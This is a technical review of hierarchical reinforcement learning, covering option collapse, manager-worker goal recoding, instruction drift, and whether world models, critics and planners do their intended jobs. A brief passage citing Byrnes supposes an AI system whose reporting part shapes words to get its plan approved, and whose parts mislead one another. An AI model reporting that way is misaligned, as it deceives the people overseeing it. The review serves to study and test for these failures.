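Designers usually want options to last for several steps and to be useful more than once. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) lists the expected benefits, including better exploration, easier credit assignment and transfer to new tasks. People may also find it easier to follow a robot that chooses "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor" than one that outputs forces for its joints. But the paper also notes that single actions are always enough to represent the best policy. An agent can therefore earn full reward without lasting skills,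 and options that learn only from the task reward can collapse in two ways.

In the first, every option stops after one step. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, explain why this happens in option-critic, a widely used method from 2017 that learns the options and their stopping rules from the task reward. The method adjusts an option's chance of stopping according to

(the value of continuing this option) − (the value of the best option available).

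This difference is zero if the current option is the best one and negative otherwise, so training sometimes raises the chance of stopping but never lowers it.

In the second collapse, one option eventually runs for the whole task and solves it alone, while the others go unused. If an option improves slightly faster than the rest, the controller selects it more often, which gives it more practice and leads the controller to select it even more.

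A remedy for one collapse can encourage the other. Some researchers penalize the agent slightly for each switch between options. If a journey takes 20 steps through three rooms, the agent makes 20 choices with one-step options, 3 with an option for each room, and 1 with an option that covers the whole journey. The penalty discourages one-step options, but it also favours the single long option over the three that the designer wanted. Other researchers train the stopping rule to make an option's end point predictable, instead of training it on reward. Liu and Jing consider both remedies stopgaps, although they leave open whether a changed training objective could be shown to help.

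In most experiments in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) give each option its own reward and let the controller choose both an option and how long to run it, from 2, 4, 8 steps and so on up to a limit. Running an option once for eight steps or twice for four gives the controller about the same reward, so they add a bonus for varied choices to keep it from always picking short runs. They report that the options did not collapse to one step, which the two-step minimum already rules out, and that the controller learned to adjust the lengths usefully. The upper limit prevents an endless run, but the controller could still pick the same option repeatedly.

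Each of these options learns values as if it would stay in control indefinitely, the same assumption that made the earlier agent wait forever. The assumption does less harm here because the controller has its own values, based on the task reward, and never adds up the options' values. After 30 billion steps of training on the game NetHack, the agents did significantly better than agents without options. That result supports the method as a whole, but a tester would still need to check each option against its own reward to know whether the option had learned its skill.

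### When extra options are spare attempts

One of the best-known results for option-critic is that an agent reaches its goal faster when it has more options. Liu and Jing tested whether this is because the agent benefits from a larger set of lasting skills. In the four-room grid where option-critic was first demonstrated, they found that the extra options served a different purpose.

The grid has 104 free cells in four connected rooms, with the goal in a doorway. Liu and Jing used five versions of it, which differed in how often the agent slipped into a neighbouring cell or jumped to a random one. They trained agents with 1, 2, 4 and 8 options for 1,000 episodes, using 350 random seeds for each condition. For the main comparisons, they froze the agents, turned off exploration inside the options, and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal exactly, with a limit of 1,000 steps.

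They first forced every option to stop after each step. If having more options helped because the skills lasted several steps, this should have removed the benefit. The table gives the average number of steps for agents that were penalized 1 for every step.

| Number of options | Learned stopping | Forced to stop after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
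| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The agents improved by about the same amount in both columns, and none of the differences between the columns was statistically clear. Learned stopping did affect the number of steps agents took during training when they were rewarded only at the goal. It reduced steps by 12 to 24 per cent with two options, but increased them by 11 to 37 per cent with eight. Liu and Jing's statement that learned stopping "plays no part" is therefore a little too strong. Learned stopping still cannot explain why more options help, since its effect gets worse as the number of options grows.

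Their theory suggests why the effect changes. If the controller and the stopping rule use the same values, the rule can only learn to stop at every step. In option-critic, the controller sometimes explores, but the stopping rule compares values without exploring, so it can block the controller's experiments. Suppose a good option gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and nothing otherwise, while a bad option always gives 0.5. If the good option gives nothing on its first two trials, which happens one time in 16, its estimated value is 0. The controller would try it again when exploring, but the stopping rule compares 0.5 with 0 and keeps the bad option running forever. With more options, there are more useful experiments to block. The rule can also help if it happens to block experiments with options that really are worse.

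### Why one option was so bad

A single option needed more than 900 steps under the step cost because it had stopped learning in much of the grid. Option-critic's original settings multiply each apparent advantage by 250 before it affects the choice of action. An advantage of only 0.008 raises an action's probability from 0.25 to about 0.71, and 0.032 raises it to about 0.999. The option therefore settles almost at once on the first action that happens to look good. It then hardly ever tries the others, and its updates shrink to nearly zero. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis, and count an option as necrotic in a cell if it has settled there on an action that no optimal policy would take.

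To test whether exploration would repair the damage, they trained agents for 500 episodes, copied them exactly, and continued training both copies. In one copy, the options now took a random action 10 per cent of the time. These agents received a reward only at the goal. Neither copy explored inside its options during the final evaluation.

| Number of options | Steps without exploration inside options | Steps after restoring exploration |
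|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

The single option improved with all 350 seeds, and after the repair it did about as well as eight unrepaired options. Once exploration was working, adding options made the agent slightly worse.

Liu and Jing then examined how the extra options affected agents that had never explored inside their options. They used the step cost and a version of the grid with frequent random jumps, so the step counts differ from those above. Individual options did not improve, but they failed in different places. With one option, it was necrotic in 59.0 per cent of cells, and with eight, the average option was necrotic in 59.4 per cent.

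| Number of options | All options necrotic (% of cells) | A working option exists, but the controller prefers a necrotic one (%) | The controller prefers a working option (%) | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0 | 0 | 41.0 | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 32.9 | 51.6 | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 53.4 | 220.5 |

With eight options, the agent almost always had at least one that worked. The controller's preferred option worked in only slightly more cells than before, yet the number of steps fell by more than three-quarters. This is probably because the controller still picked an option at random a tenth of the time, which can free the agent from a bad choice if another option works in that cell.

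The parts that designers call lasting skills were therefore serving as spare attempts at the same simple job, choosing the next move. This report calls that substitution. It couldn't be seen from the final score, because more spare attempts and more useful skills would both make the agent faster. Two measurements separated these two explanations. The first forced the options to stop, which removed the property that makes them lasting skills. The second compared the average failure rate with the joint failure rate, and showed that the gain came from having several options, not better ones.

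If the eight options had failed independently, all of them would have been necrotic in about 1.5 per cent of cells instead of 3.9 per cent. By Liu and Jing's figures, eight options are worth 6.2 independent attempts under the step cost and 4.1 when the only reward is at the goal. Their summary, that a set of options is worth about half as many independent attempts, therefore fits only the second case. How much a spare option helps depends on how differently the options fail, which depends on how they trained.

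### How far the grid result extends

The necrosis test requires a list of acceptable actions for every situation. Liu and Jing could calculate this list for 103 cells, but nobody can for NetHack or a robot. A tester there would need a trusted policy for comparison, or indirect signs, such as an option that gives one action nearly all the probability in each situation and whose updates have nearly stopped.

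The settings are also extreme, which might make the problem look more common than it is. To check this, Liu and Jing trained neural networks on continuous versions of the same floor plan, with 50 seeds. In one version, where the agent controlled its acceleration, the options' choices were far less sensitive to small advantages. A single option still needed 970 of the 1,000 steps allowed, while two ways of adding exploration reduced this to 250 and 156. With the better of the two, the number of steps rose steadily as options were added, from 156 with one to 221 with eight. Adding exploration therefore works beyond the original table of cells, although these figures come from training episodes and Liu and Jing could not measure necrosis directly.

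All of this evidence comes from option-critic on one floor plan with one fixed goal. A single working policy is enough for that task, so lasting skills could add little. The experiments do not test whether options help an agent that must reach many goals, and they provide little evidence about options with their own rewards. A natural next test would be to train the options on several goals, freeze them, and give the controller a new goal. If lasting skills matter, forcing the options to stop after every step should slow the controller's learning, even after exploration has repaired each option.

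## Checking managers and workers that pass goals or instructions

In option-critic, the controller chooses which option runs but doesn't tell the option what to achieve. In feudal reinforcement learning, a manager sends a worker a goal, and the worker earns reward for reaching it. Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, tried this design in a maze of 32 × 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, then divided each quarter again, and so on, with a manager for each area. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the exit inside the current area.

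A worker earns reward only for carrying out its order, even if the order was a mistake or disobeying it would solve the task. The orders don't need to have a meaning at first. The order "south" comes to mean a southward move because only that move earns the reward. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which describes a neural network version, explains why this separate reward matters. If gradients from the worker trained the manager end to end, the goals would be internal signals with no meaning of their own.

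The maze system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, but it later became much faster. Its workers also learned moves that the current task never used, such as going east between two particular quarters, which is good evidence that they followed orders instead of memorising one route. However, every worker has to learn to follow every order, useful or not. Ahilan and Dayan (2019) found in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that a feudal team with several workers acting at once did substantially better than teams with a shared reward, as long as the manager had adequate subgoals to choose from.

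### How a manager learns to ask for the wrong place

The worker's reward depends on the goal it receives, but the manager's reward usually depends only on the task. Suppose a robot has to stop at a door 10 metres down a corridor. The manager sets a distance as the goal, and the worker controls the legs.

1. The worker is still learning, and it stops after 80 per cent of any distance requested.
2. The manager requests 10 metres. The robot stops at 8, and the manager earns nothing.
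3. While exploring, the manager requests 12.5 metres. The robot stops at 10, and the manager earns its reward.
4. Training makes the request for 12.5 more likely, until the manager always asks for a point 2.5 metres beyond the door.

The robot now reaches the door every time, although the manager never sets the door as the goal and the worker never reaches the goal it is given. This is recoding, because a goal of 12.5 now produces a movement of 10. It is unstable because the worker's own reward still trains it to travel the full distance set by the manager, so the robot walks past the door as the worker improves. Replacing the worker with a better one would cause the same failure immediately.

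### Keeping the meaning of a goal stable

Dayan and Hinton prevented this by letting a manager learn from a move only if every level below it had followed its instructions. The manager in the corridor would learn nothing when it set a goal of 12.5 and the worker reached 10. The rule wastes a lot of experience because an untrained worker rarely follows its instructions.

Later methods train repeatedly on stored records of past moves. A record made with an old worker can mislead a manager that now has a better one, so these methods rewrite the records. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, which replaces the goal in an old record with one that would make the current worker take the same actions. It tries ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random goals close to that change.

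*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which uses a simpler rule. HAC replaces the requested goal with the place the robot reached, as if the manager had requested that place and a perfect worker had reached it. The table shows what a manager would learn under each rule from the trip where it requested 12.5 metres.

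| Rule | While the worker falls short | After the worker becomes accurate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Requested 12.5, reached 10 | Requested 12.5, reached 10 |
| HIRO | Requested 12.5, reached 10 | Requested 10, reached 10 |
| HAC | Requested 10, reached 10 | Requested 10, reached 10 |
| Dayan and Hinton | Nothing | Nothing |

HIRO updates the manager's records as the worker changes, but it does not ensure that the manager's goals are the places the worker is meant to reach. While the worker falls short, the manager can keep setting a goal of 12.5 metres. HAC trains the manager to set the door as the goal, but the worker then stops at 8 metres until it improves.

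HAC's rewritten records contain only places that the level below reached within its limit of H attempts, so the manager learns nothing about more distant places and may overvalue them. As a safeguard, Levy and colleagues test 30 per cent of the subgoals. During a test, the lower levels must act without exploratory noise, and if they miss the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty of −H. The request for 10 metres would also fail this test as long as the worker stops at 8. But rewritten records greatly outnumber test records, so the penalty only slightly lowers the value of a reachable subgoal.

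When Levy and colleagues removed the tests, managers always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in time. That level then had to learn very long sequences of actions, so it had taken over the manager's job of dividing up the task. Penalising managers for every missed subgoal, including those missed during noisy exploration, also gave worse results. Levy and colleagues think this made managers choose subgoals that were too close, so they had to plan long sequences of small steps.

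It is unclear from the scores which rewriting rule is better. HAC beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, but HAC also lets each level learn from goals the level reached by accident, which HIRO does not. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the rules on a U-shaped maze and found that HIRO's did better on average over five runs. HIRO did quite well on easier tasks without any rewriting, and rewriting mattered most when the robot had to move a block to clear or bridge its path.

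Another option is to train the worker first and then freeze it, so that it doesn't change while the manager learns. In HIRO's tests, this worked best for collecting apples in an open space. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed to learn new movements as the robot reached new places.

Even a manager with up-to-date records has trouble learning from failure, because a bad goal and a good goal that the worker could not reach both earn a low reward. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) adds the worker's expected reward to the manager's objective, with a weight between 0.005 and 0.02, and reports better results than existing methods on several long tasks. This discourages unreachable goals but would not correct the manager in the corridor, because the worker misses by 2.5 metres when the manager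 requests 12.5 metres and by 2 metres when it requests 10 metres, and only the first request earns the task reward.

A designer can also define in advance what makes a manager's plan achievable. In *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025), the high-level model may give a move between two areas a high probability only if some low-level skill can make that move with high probability and in few steps. The right probability often depends on where the robot entered the area, so the model's probabilities also depend on the area it came from. Cipollone and colleagues prove that any plan in such a model can be translated into low-level behaviour whose value is close to what the model predicts. The designer still has to divide the environment into areas.

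None of the success rates above measures whether workers reach the goals they receive. To test the worker, a tester can send it goals that the manager did not choose and record how far it ends from each. The worker in the corridor would fall short by 20 per cent every time. To test the manager, the tester can replace the worker with a simulator that puts the robot exactly at each goal the manager sets. The robot would then end up 2.5 metres past the door.

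### Whether hierarchy helps for the reasons people give

Researchers usually claim that a manager makes learning easier because it makes fewer, longer-lasting decisions and because it decides in meaningful units, such as positions instead of joint forces. They claim that both properties also improve exploration. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested these claims separately on four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push blocks. HIRO did well, while ordinary single-level agents made almost no progress.

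Researchers trained a single-level "shadow" agent alongside HIRO to separate learning from exploration. The shadow took 30 per cent of its training data from HIRO's experience and 70 per cent from its own. It performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the maze, provided that it learned from rewards summed over several steps. This is evidence against the idea that meaningful goals make learning easier, because the shadow should then have fallen behind. Without HIRO's experience, summed rewards were not enough to match HIRO's performance.

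Nachum and colleagues then tried to reproduce the exploration without a manager. Their first method trained two single-level agents, one to solve the task and the other to reach random goals, and switched between them at random every few steps. The second trained five agents on the task and let a randomly chosen one take control for a while. Each method roughly matched HIRO on three of the four tasks, but each failed on a different task. The second method resembles the spare attempts that Liu and Jing found in option-critic, since its agents also have no separate skills to learn.

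Nachum and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helped on these tasks mainly by improving exploration. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a manager has learned to plan. But the experiments do not rule out that the goals set by HIRO's manager contributed to the score. A tester could check this by replacing the manager's goals with random ones in a trained HIRO agent and measuring how far the score falls.

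The results also do not rule out other benefits. Using separate networks for the two levels consistently improved performance. The tests did not include transfer to new tasks, where a worker that can reach any goal should be most useful. All the goals were positions, so the tests provide no evidence about goals whose meaning the system has to learn.

### When the goals are sentences

In a latent language policy, the manager is an instructor that sends commands in English, and the worker is an executor that acts on them. People can read the commands, and the executor usually starts by learning from human examples. But if both parts are then trained on the final result, the executor gets no separate reward for following the commands, and the words can lose their ordinary meanings.

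Jacob and colleagues work out when this happens in the signalling game described earlier. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The pair earns 1 if the executor presses red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise. Let I be the probability that the instructor sends the correct English command, and E the probability that the executor obeys it literally. If the two shapes are equally common, the expected reward is

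½ × I × E + ½ × (1 − I) × (1 − E) + ½ × I × E + ½ × (1 − I) × (1 − E) = I × E + (1 − I) × (1 − E).

This is highest when I and E are both 1, or both 0 as in the reversed code.

Training raises I at a rate proportional to E − ½, and E at a rate proportional to I − ½, so each part moves towards the meaning the other currently favours. Jacob and colleagues solve these equations for very small training steps and find that the English meanings survive if I + E starts above 1. If it starts below 1, both values fall to 0, and "push red" ends up meaning blue.

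An executor can therefore start with the right meanings and lose them. Suppose training on human examples has brought E to 0.7, but the instructor starts at I = 0.2. The sum is 0.9, which is below 1, so the executor picks up the instructor's wrong meanings. If the instructor had started at 0.4, the sum would have been 1.1 and the executor would have corrected it. When every starting value of I is equally likely, the chance of drift is 1 − E, so better training on human examples reduces the risk but does not remove it.

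A second game reverses the rewards, so that a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each game has its own instructor, but the two games share one executor. If both instructors start with the same habits, a habit that is wrong in one game is right in the other, and the instructors' effects on the executor cancel. The instructors then adapt to the executor, and their messages strengthen the meanings it already gives them. Jacob and colleagues prove that, in this case, an executor starting with E above ½ never drifts.

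The proof depends on the identical start. Let I₁ and I₂ be the probabilities that the two instructors send "push red" for a triangle. If E starts at 0.7, I₁ at 0.2 and I₂ at 0.8, both instructors begin with the reversed meanings, and the same equations take E to 0. The proof covers only parts with a single adjustable number each, and Jacob and colleagues leave more complex parts to future work.

### Drift in a strategy game

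Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and attacks an opponent's base. The instructor chose from the 500 commands people had used most often, such as "attack with dragon", and the executor controlled every unit. Both parts first learned to imitate people from 5,392 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they then received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw.

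Some executors trained only on the original game. Others trained on three versions that differed in how strong each kind of unit was against the others, with a separate instructor for each version. All the instructors started from the same parameters. Jacob and colleagues tested for drift by pairing each trained executor with the instructor that had trained only by imitating people. The table gives the percentage of games won under the original rules.

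| Executor trained on | Training games in total | With its own instructor | With the imitating instructor | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 15,000 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 17.3 |
| One version | 45,000 | 86.9 | 59.2 | 27.7 |
| Three versions | 45,000 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 15.8 |
| Three versions | 135,000 | 90.6 | 67.2 | 23.4 |

The two rows with 45,000 total games give the fairest comparison. The executor trained on one version did much better than the executor trained on several versions when each played with its own instructor, but slightly worse with the imitating instructor, so more of its success depended on its partner. With instructors trained on three other versions, the executor trained on several versions led by 2.4 to 4.2 percentage points.

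Part of the drop comes from the imitating instructor choosing weaker strategies, rather than from drift. Every trained executor won far more games with this instructor than the 30.3 per cent won by the original imitating pair, so most commands must still have worked. The instructors also contributed to the wins. On one of the other versions, replacing a suitable instructor with a random one reduced the win rate from 88.3 to 33.2 per cent.

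Jacob and colleagues tested this more directly by sending the executor commands to build particular units and recording what it built. For each unit named in a command, they calculated the share of wrong units, then added up these shares. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained on one version of the game and 1.98 for the one trained on three. Commands containing the word "swordman" were especially likely to produce a spearman. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall in the original game, so an executor that builds them instead wins more often. Training on versions with different unit strengths probably helps because a substitution that wins games in one version can lose them in another.

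The same kind of test suits a robot that receives instructions from a language model. If every training scene with a cup on the table comes with the instruction "pick up the cup", the low-level policy can learn to ignore the words. A tester can put a cup and a bowl on the table and give the instruction for each in turn, from the same starting position. As with the pairs of original and rewritten passages, the robot should pass only if it follows both instructions correctly.

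### Measuring drift in the messages

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, measured drift with a game about pictures. A speaker describes one of two similar pictures, and a listener has to pick the right one. They distinguish three kinds of drift:

- Structural drift makes messages ungrammatical. They measure it by the probability that a general language model gives to the message. One speaker produced "it is camping camping camping".
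- Semantic drift makes messages false of the picture. They measure it with a model that has learned to caption pictures, and by counting the words that the message shares with human captions. One speaker used "tree" for the ground.
- Pragmatic drift makes people interpret a message differently from the listener that trained with the speaker. They measure it by the difference between that listener's score and people's.

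The table gives the percentage of difficult pairs on which each listener chose correctly. Guessing would score 50.

| Speaker | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a code from scratch | 98 | 50 |
| Captioning model, no training on the game | 77 | 78 |
| Captioning model, retrained on the game's reward | 82 | 62 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving its original language | 79 | 69 |
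| Frozen captioning model, with a learned score for choosing among its sentences | 92 | 81 |
| Frozen captioning model, choosing by a prediction of the listener's answer | 83 | 86 |

Retraining the captioning model improved its score with its partner but made it less useful to people. The frozen models avoided most of this because the reward could affect only which of 20 sentences they sent, but they could still drift. In another experiment, the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the correct picture, so every message was grammatical and true. As Lazaridou and colleagues let training change more of the speaker and listener, the listener's score rose from 88 to 96 per cent, while people's scores fell from 92 to 88 per cent.

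In one case, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. People had to guess, but the trained listener chose correctly, so the pair had apparently given the sentence an extra meaning. Checking the messages for grammar and truth would not reveal this code. Finding it requires testing the messages on a listener that did not train with the speaker.

Such a listener can also provide the reward. Lazaridou and colleagues trained one on human captions, froze it and used it to train new speakers. People's scores rose from 69 to 75 per cent for the retrained captioning model with the penalty, and from 81 to 86 per cent for the frozen model with the learned score. They rose by one point for the other frozen model, and fell from 71 to 68 per cent for a speaker that kept practising captioning while it learned the game.

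## Checking the world model, critic and planner inside one agent

Some agents split each decision among several parts. A world model predicts what will follow each possible action, a critic estimates future reward, and a policy or planner chooses the action. Whether each part ends up doing its job depends on the feedback it receives.

### Why a predictor has to teach the chooser

A predictor can compare its output with what happened. If it gave rain a 30 per cent chance and it rained, the number should have been higher, and training can raise it. An agent that takes the coast road and receives a reward of 5 learns much less. It doesn't know what reward the mountain road would have brought, and if the reward arrives an hour later, it doesn't know which turning led to it. Demski (2019), in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, calls this difference the gradient gap. Predictive learning gets a direction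 for improvement "for free", whereas learning to act needs another source for one.

In actor-critic learning, the critic's estimates are used to train the policy. Suppose the critic estimates a total future reward of 5 before a turn and 7 after it, with no reward in between. The turn appears to be 2 better than expected, so training makes the policy more likely to take it again. If the true values were 5 and 3, the turn was a mistake, and the critic's error has made the policy more likely to repeat it.

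Policy-gradient methods can work without a critic by crediting a reward to all the actions that came before it and relying on the errors to average out. Demski accepts this, but points out that the feedback is much noisier and that the agent apparently has to encounter the same situations repeatedly. An agent that plays one game thousands of times does, so a learned predictor is useful there but not essential. The case for a learned predictor is stronger when the agent has a single long run of experience that never repeats.

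### How reward can corrupt a predictor

A critic is useful only if accuracy alone shapes its estimates. Suppose a delivery robot earns 4 on average by the canal path and 7 by the ring road. With an accurate critic, it learns to take the ring road. Now suppose training also rewards the critic for high estimates, which adds 4 to its estimate for whichever route the robot currently plans to take. A robot that starts on the canal path gets estimates of 8 for the canal and 7 for the road, while one that starts on the ring road gets 4 for the canal and 11 for the road. The critic now favours the current plan, so each robot keeps the route it started with.

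Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, describes the same problem in a person. Ned is camping when a scuttling noise wakes him, and he opens his eyes to see a huge spider racing at him. A learning rule then adjusts his whole brain to make that experience less likely. As intended, Ned becomes less keen on camping in the outback. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

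If the bad signal came from a bite, further training would probably undo the damage to Ned's vision, since seeing worse would get him bitten more often. The damage can last if the signal comes from his own recognition of the spider. Byrnes suggests this is why the brain regions that calculate reward seem to do little or no learning. A tester should therefore check whether a part's output feeds into the score that trains it.

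### Parasites in an economy of rules

Demski takes an example of corrupted credit from classifier systems, which John Holland began developing in the 1970s. A classifier system is a collection of small rules that activate one another. Under Holland's bucket-brigade algorithm, a rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it, which then did the same. These payments were supposed to sustain chains of useful rules.

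They also sustained parasites, which were rules that activated useful rules without contributing anything. Suppose one rule notices a locked door and activates a second rule that turns the key. Opening the door earns 10, and the second rule passes back 4. If a third rule also activates the key-turner whenever a door is in view, it collects half of the 4. The third rule's wealth grows even though it is idling, so a part's earnings are poor evidence that it contributes. Removing the third rule would reveal the idling, because the door would still open.

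Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blame the lack of clear ownership. Many of Holland's rules were active at once and shared the reward, so a rule could profit by being active at the right moment even if its action did harm. Their system, Hayek, auctions control of the whole task to one small program at a time. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward plus the next winning bid.

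Suppose program A pays 2 for control and does half the task, and program B pays A 6, finishes the task and earns 10. Each gains 4. A program that does nothing would have to outbid B to take control after A. If it paid 7, it could sell control to B for only 6, so it would lose 1 each time and eventually run out of money.

Hayek learned to solve almost all block-stacking problems with target stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. When Baum and Durdanovic picked the winning bidder at random, with higher bids more likely to win, the system never solved problems with more than 6 blocks. When they broke the rule that every payment must come from someone, the programs learned to exploit the free money instead of solving the task.

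Clear ownership removes parasites, but it doesn't determine which program does which part of the task. A and B could divide the task at a different point and still earn 10 between them. Hayek's designers had no particular job in mind for either program. A designer who does would still have to test whether each program does its intended job.

### Separate signals for separate parts

The standard protection is to train the predictor only for accuracy and let reward train only the policy. Demski finds this two-level design unsatisfying, partly because it seems odd for an agent to need two kinds of learning. An agent also cannot predict everything, so it should concentrate on what matters for its task, but letting usefulness influence the predictor risks corrupting it. Demski also worries that an agent able to modify itself might dismantle the protected predictor, since accuracy is not the rest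 of the agent's goal. Demski presents much of this as conjecture.

Byrnes is less worried about an agent whose parts have different goals. People can use a pocket calculator that doesn't share their goals, and someone who could edit their own brain would have good reason to keep their eyesight accurate.

Separate signals can also train behaviour that a single signal cannot. A young bird has to learn its song and decide how much time to spend practising. If better singing always brings more reward, the birds that most need practice get the least reward from it. In the solution that Byrnes attributes to evolution, the part that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds better, and the part that schedules practice gets more when the song sounds worse. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* likewise proposes that the brain probably has many specialised training signals for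 different parts of the cortex.

Byrnes applies the idea to an AI system that is designing a solar panel and reporting on its work. If one reward trains both the planning and the reporting, the system may choose its words to get the panel built rather than to inform people. Byrnes would give the part that chooses words a separate reward for clear and honest communication, but has no specific plan for doing so.

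Byrnes acknowledges that the parts could then start to deceive one another. For example, the planning part could give the reporting part a misleading account of its plan, which the reporting part would repeat accurately. Testing the reporting part alone would not reveal this, so the tester would have to compare the report with what the system does next.

### MuZero predicts only what matters for the task

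MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, deals with part of Demski's practical difficulty. It lets usefulness determine what the model predicts, but not whether a prediction counts as correct. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

- The representation function turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
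- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a value, which estimates future reward, and a policy, which gives a probability for each action.

A search procedure uses these functions to try out sequences of actions before MuZero makes a move.

During training, the model follows a recorded game for five steps. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, the predicted value with later results, and the policy with the choices the search made. Nothing compares the hidden state with the real board or screen, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that this state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

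Prediction and choice are not completely separate. In board games, MuZero's value function learns from the final result. In Atari games, it learns from several steps of real reward plus an estimate from MuZero's own search, so errors in the value function can affect its own training target.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a theory of such models. It uses the Bellman update, which estimates the value of a situation as

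reward + γ × (value of the next situation),

averaged over the actions the policy might take and the situations that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose opening a door earns 1 and leads to a red room, but a model predicts that it leads to a blue room. If a value function assigns 5 to both rooms and γ is 0.9, the model gives an update of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is correct. The model is value equivalent to the real environment for this value function, although it is wrong about where the door leads. If a second value function assigns 5 to the red room and 2 to the blue one, the correct update is still 5.5 but the model gives 2.8, so the model is not value equivalent for that function.

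Each extra value function adds equations that the model must satisfy. In an environment with 10 situations and 4 actions, a model has 360 transition probabilities to learn. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound on how many of these stay free when the rewards are known and the policies cover every action in every situation. Under that bound, five independent value functions leave at most 200 free, and ten leave only the true model.

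This result assumes that the model uses the environment's own states. But MuZero learns its hidden states, so the earlier argument about invertible functions still applies. Training could encode the hidden states differently and adjust the functions that read them, without changing any prediction.

Value equivalence keeps a small model from wasting capacity on irrelevant detail. In experiments on simple grid, catching and balancing tasks, Grimm and colleagues found that value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, especially when the models were small.

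### Where MuZero's model fails

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well such a model supports planning. They trained 30 MuZero agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the models predicted with those the agents would actually have received.

The models' predictions for the agent's own behaviour were nearly perfect over short horizons, but the errors grew as the horizon lengthened to the 5 or 10 steps used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent, even for the policy that had generated their data.

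They also tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the policies the same agent learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot identify a better plan if the model predicts the wrong rewards for it.

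MuZero's search normally first considers the actions its policy favours. To test the model without this help, He and colleagues made the search treat all actions alike and replaced the value function with random play inside the model. This "free search" failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search using the real rules. The Breakout failure is weaker evidence against the model, because removing the guidance there harmed search with the learned model no more than search with the real rules.

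When the policy guided the search again, planning improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than planning with the real rules did. In Breakout, it did not improve on the policy alone. The policy's guidance had made the model's weakness hard to see because it kept the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Measurements in Cart Pole confirmed that the model's prediction errors were smaller in guided searches.

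This helps to explain an apparently conflicting result in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero about 100 times as much search time as in training, and its search still did as well as that of AlphaZero, an earlier system that is given the rules. MuZero's policy and value function guided that search, so the result shows that the parts plan well together, but not that the model can evaluate unfamiliar plans by itself.

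The policy can also take over from the search. In Atari games, MuZero's trained policy played well without any search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that it had absorbed the benefits of planning. Training encourages this because the policy learns to copy the search's choices. This is useful for fast play, but it is a problem for anyone who expects the planner to find new solutions when conditions change.

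### Telling a designed departure from an accidental one

Whether MuZero's model does the wrong job depends on the role its designer had in mind.

| Possible role for the model | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the board or screen | Training doesn't require it | No mismatch, because MuZero's designers did not assign this role |
| Predict rewards for the agent's own behaviour | Accurate over short horizons, with growing errors | The right job, done imperfectly |
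| Evaluate plans the agent rarely tries | Less accurate the more unlikely the plan | A mismatch if the designer needs this |

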